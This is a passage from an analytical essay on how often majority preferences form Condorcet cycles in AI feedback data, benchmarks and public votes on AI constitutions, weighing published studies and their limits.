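Because the weights are limited, every new response also competes seriously with the best one. Suppose one response has ten times the weight of each alternative. An evaluator has a 53 per cent chance of ranking it first against nine alternatives, but only a 1 per cent chance against 990. Most of the extra responses from a real model would be paraphrases, which people would rank close together, or plainly worse answers, which they would rank last. Neither would compete nearly as much with the best response.

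Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that models trained with a reward model "will fail to effectively represent human preferences". A single cycle means that no reward model can match every majority, but 120 responses have 7,140 pairs, and if there were only one three-way cycle, a reward model could match the majority on all but one pair. They acknowledge that they haven't measured the size of the error, and that evaluators in practice usually rank only a few responses.

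### What the feedback data show

There seems to be no good published measurement of how often majority preferences cycle when people judge the same AI outputs. Many preference datasets can't provide one because they contain only two responses to each prompt, and a cycle needs at least three. They can still show how often evaluators disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined two such datasets, MultiPref (10,000 pairs) and HelpSteer2 (12,000 pairs). In HelpSteer2, evaluators clearly disagreed about which response was better in 24 per cent of cases.

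Researchers who want to train models on cyclic preferences have had to construct them. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed which quality decided each comparison. Response A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) still relies on cycles built in a similar way. Such datasets can test whether a model can learn a cycle, but they don't show how often cycles occur, because researchers searched for the ones they contain.

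Other studies measure how inconsistent individual judges are. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that AI judges of long answers violated transitivity at rates from 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that typical human evaluators often gave inconsistent scores to similar prompts. Condorcet cycles arise among people who are each consistent, so neither result shows that groups have cyclic preferences. Careless answers can be mistaken for such a cycle. If the answers to the three pairwise comparisons among three options are guesses, two of the eight possible patterns are cycles, so on average a quarter of such sets will appear cyclic even if nobody disagrees.

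AI benchmarks offer an indirect comparison, with performance measures as the voters. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles among three language models at a time and found at least one in 51 of 57 exam subjects. On formal logic, for example, most measures ranked GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. But majorities were usually consistent within any one set of models. With 23 models there are 1,771 groups of three, so a search can find a cycle in almost every subject even if any given group is unlikely to contain one.

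Properly measuring how often human majorities cycle would require several evaluators to rank the same three or more responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* exercise collected such rankings. Researchers could count the cycles in such data, then draw new samples of evaluators to see which persist.

### Which AI votes resemble elections

The election figures are a reasonable guide when a large public chooses among a few options that differ mainly in one respect, such as four levels of caution for an assistant. A cycle at the top should then be rare, perhaps one vote in 100, though a system that held enough votes would still produce one.

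A small committee is more like the online polls. One member's ranking can decide several majorities at once, and ties are common if the number of members is even. The software committee's perfectly symmetric cycle is unusual, but a committee that regularly votes on nine options should expect to have no Condorcet winner occasionally.

Choosing a whole constitution or the best possible wording of an answer is closer to the situation Liu and colleagues describe. If a public can accept or reject each of ten principles, there are 1,024 possible constitutions, and the principles may concern different issues. A cycle somewhere among so many options is very likely. Whether it would include the options people like best depends on how their opinions on the separate issues are related, and nobody has measured that for a real AI constitution.

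A developer can make such a vote more like an election by offering a shortlist of four constitutions. This would probably make a cycle much less likely, but whoever writes the shortlist could leave off a constitution that would have beaten all four.
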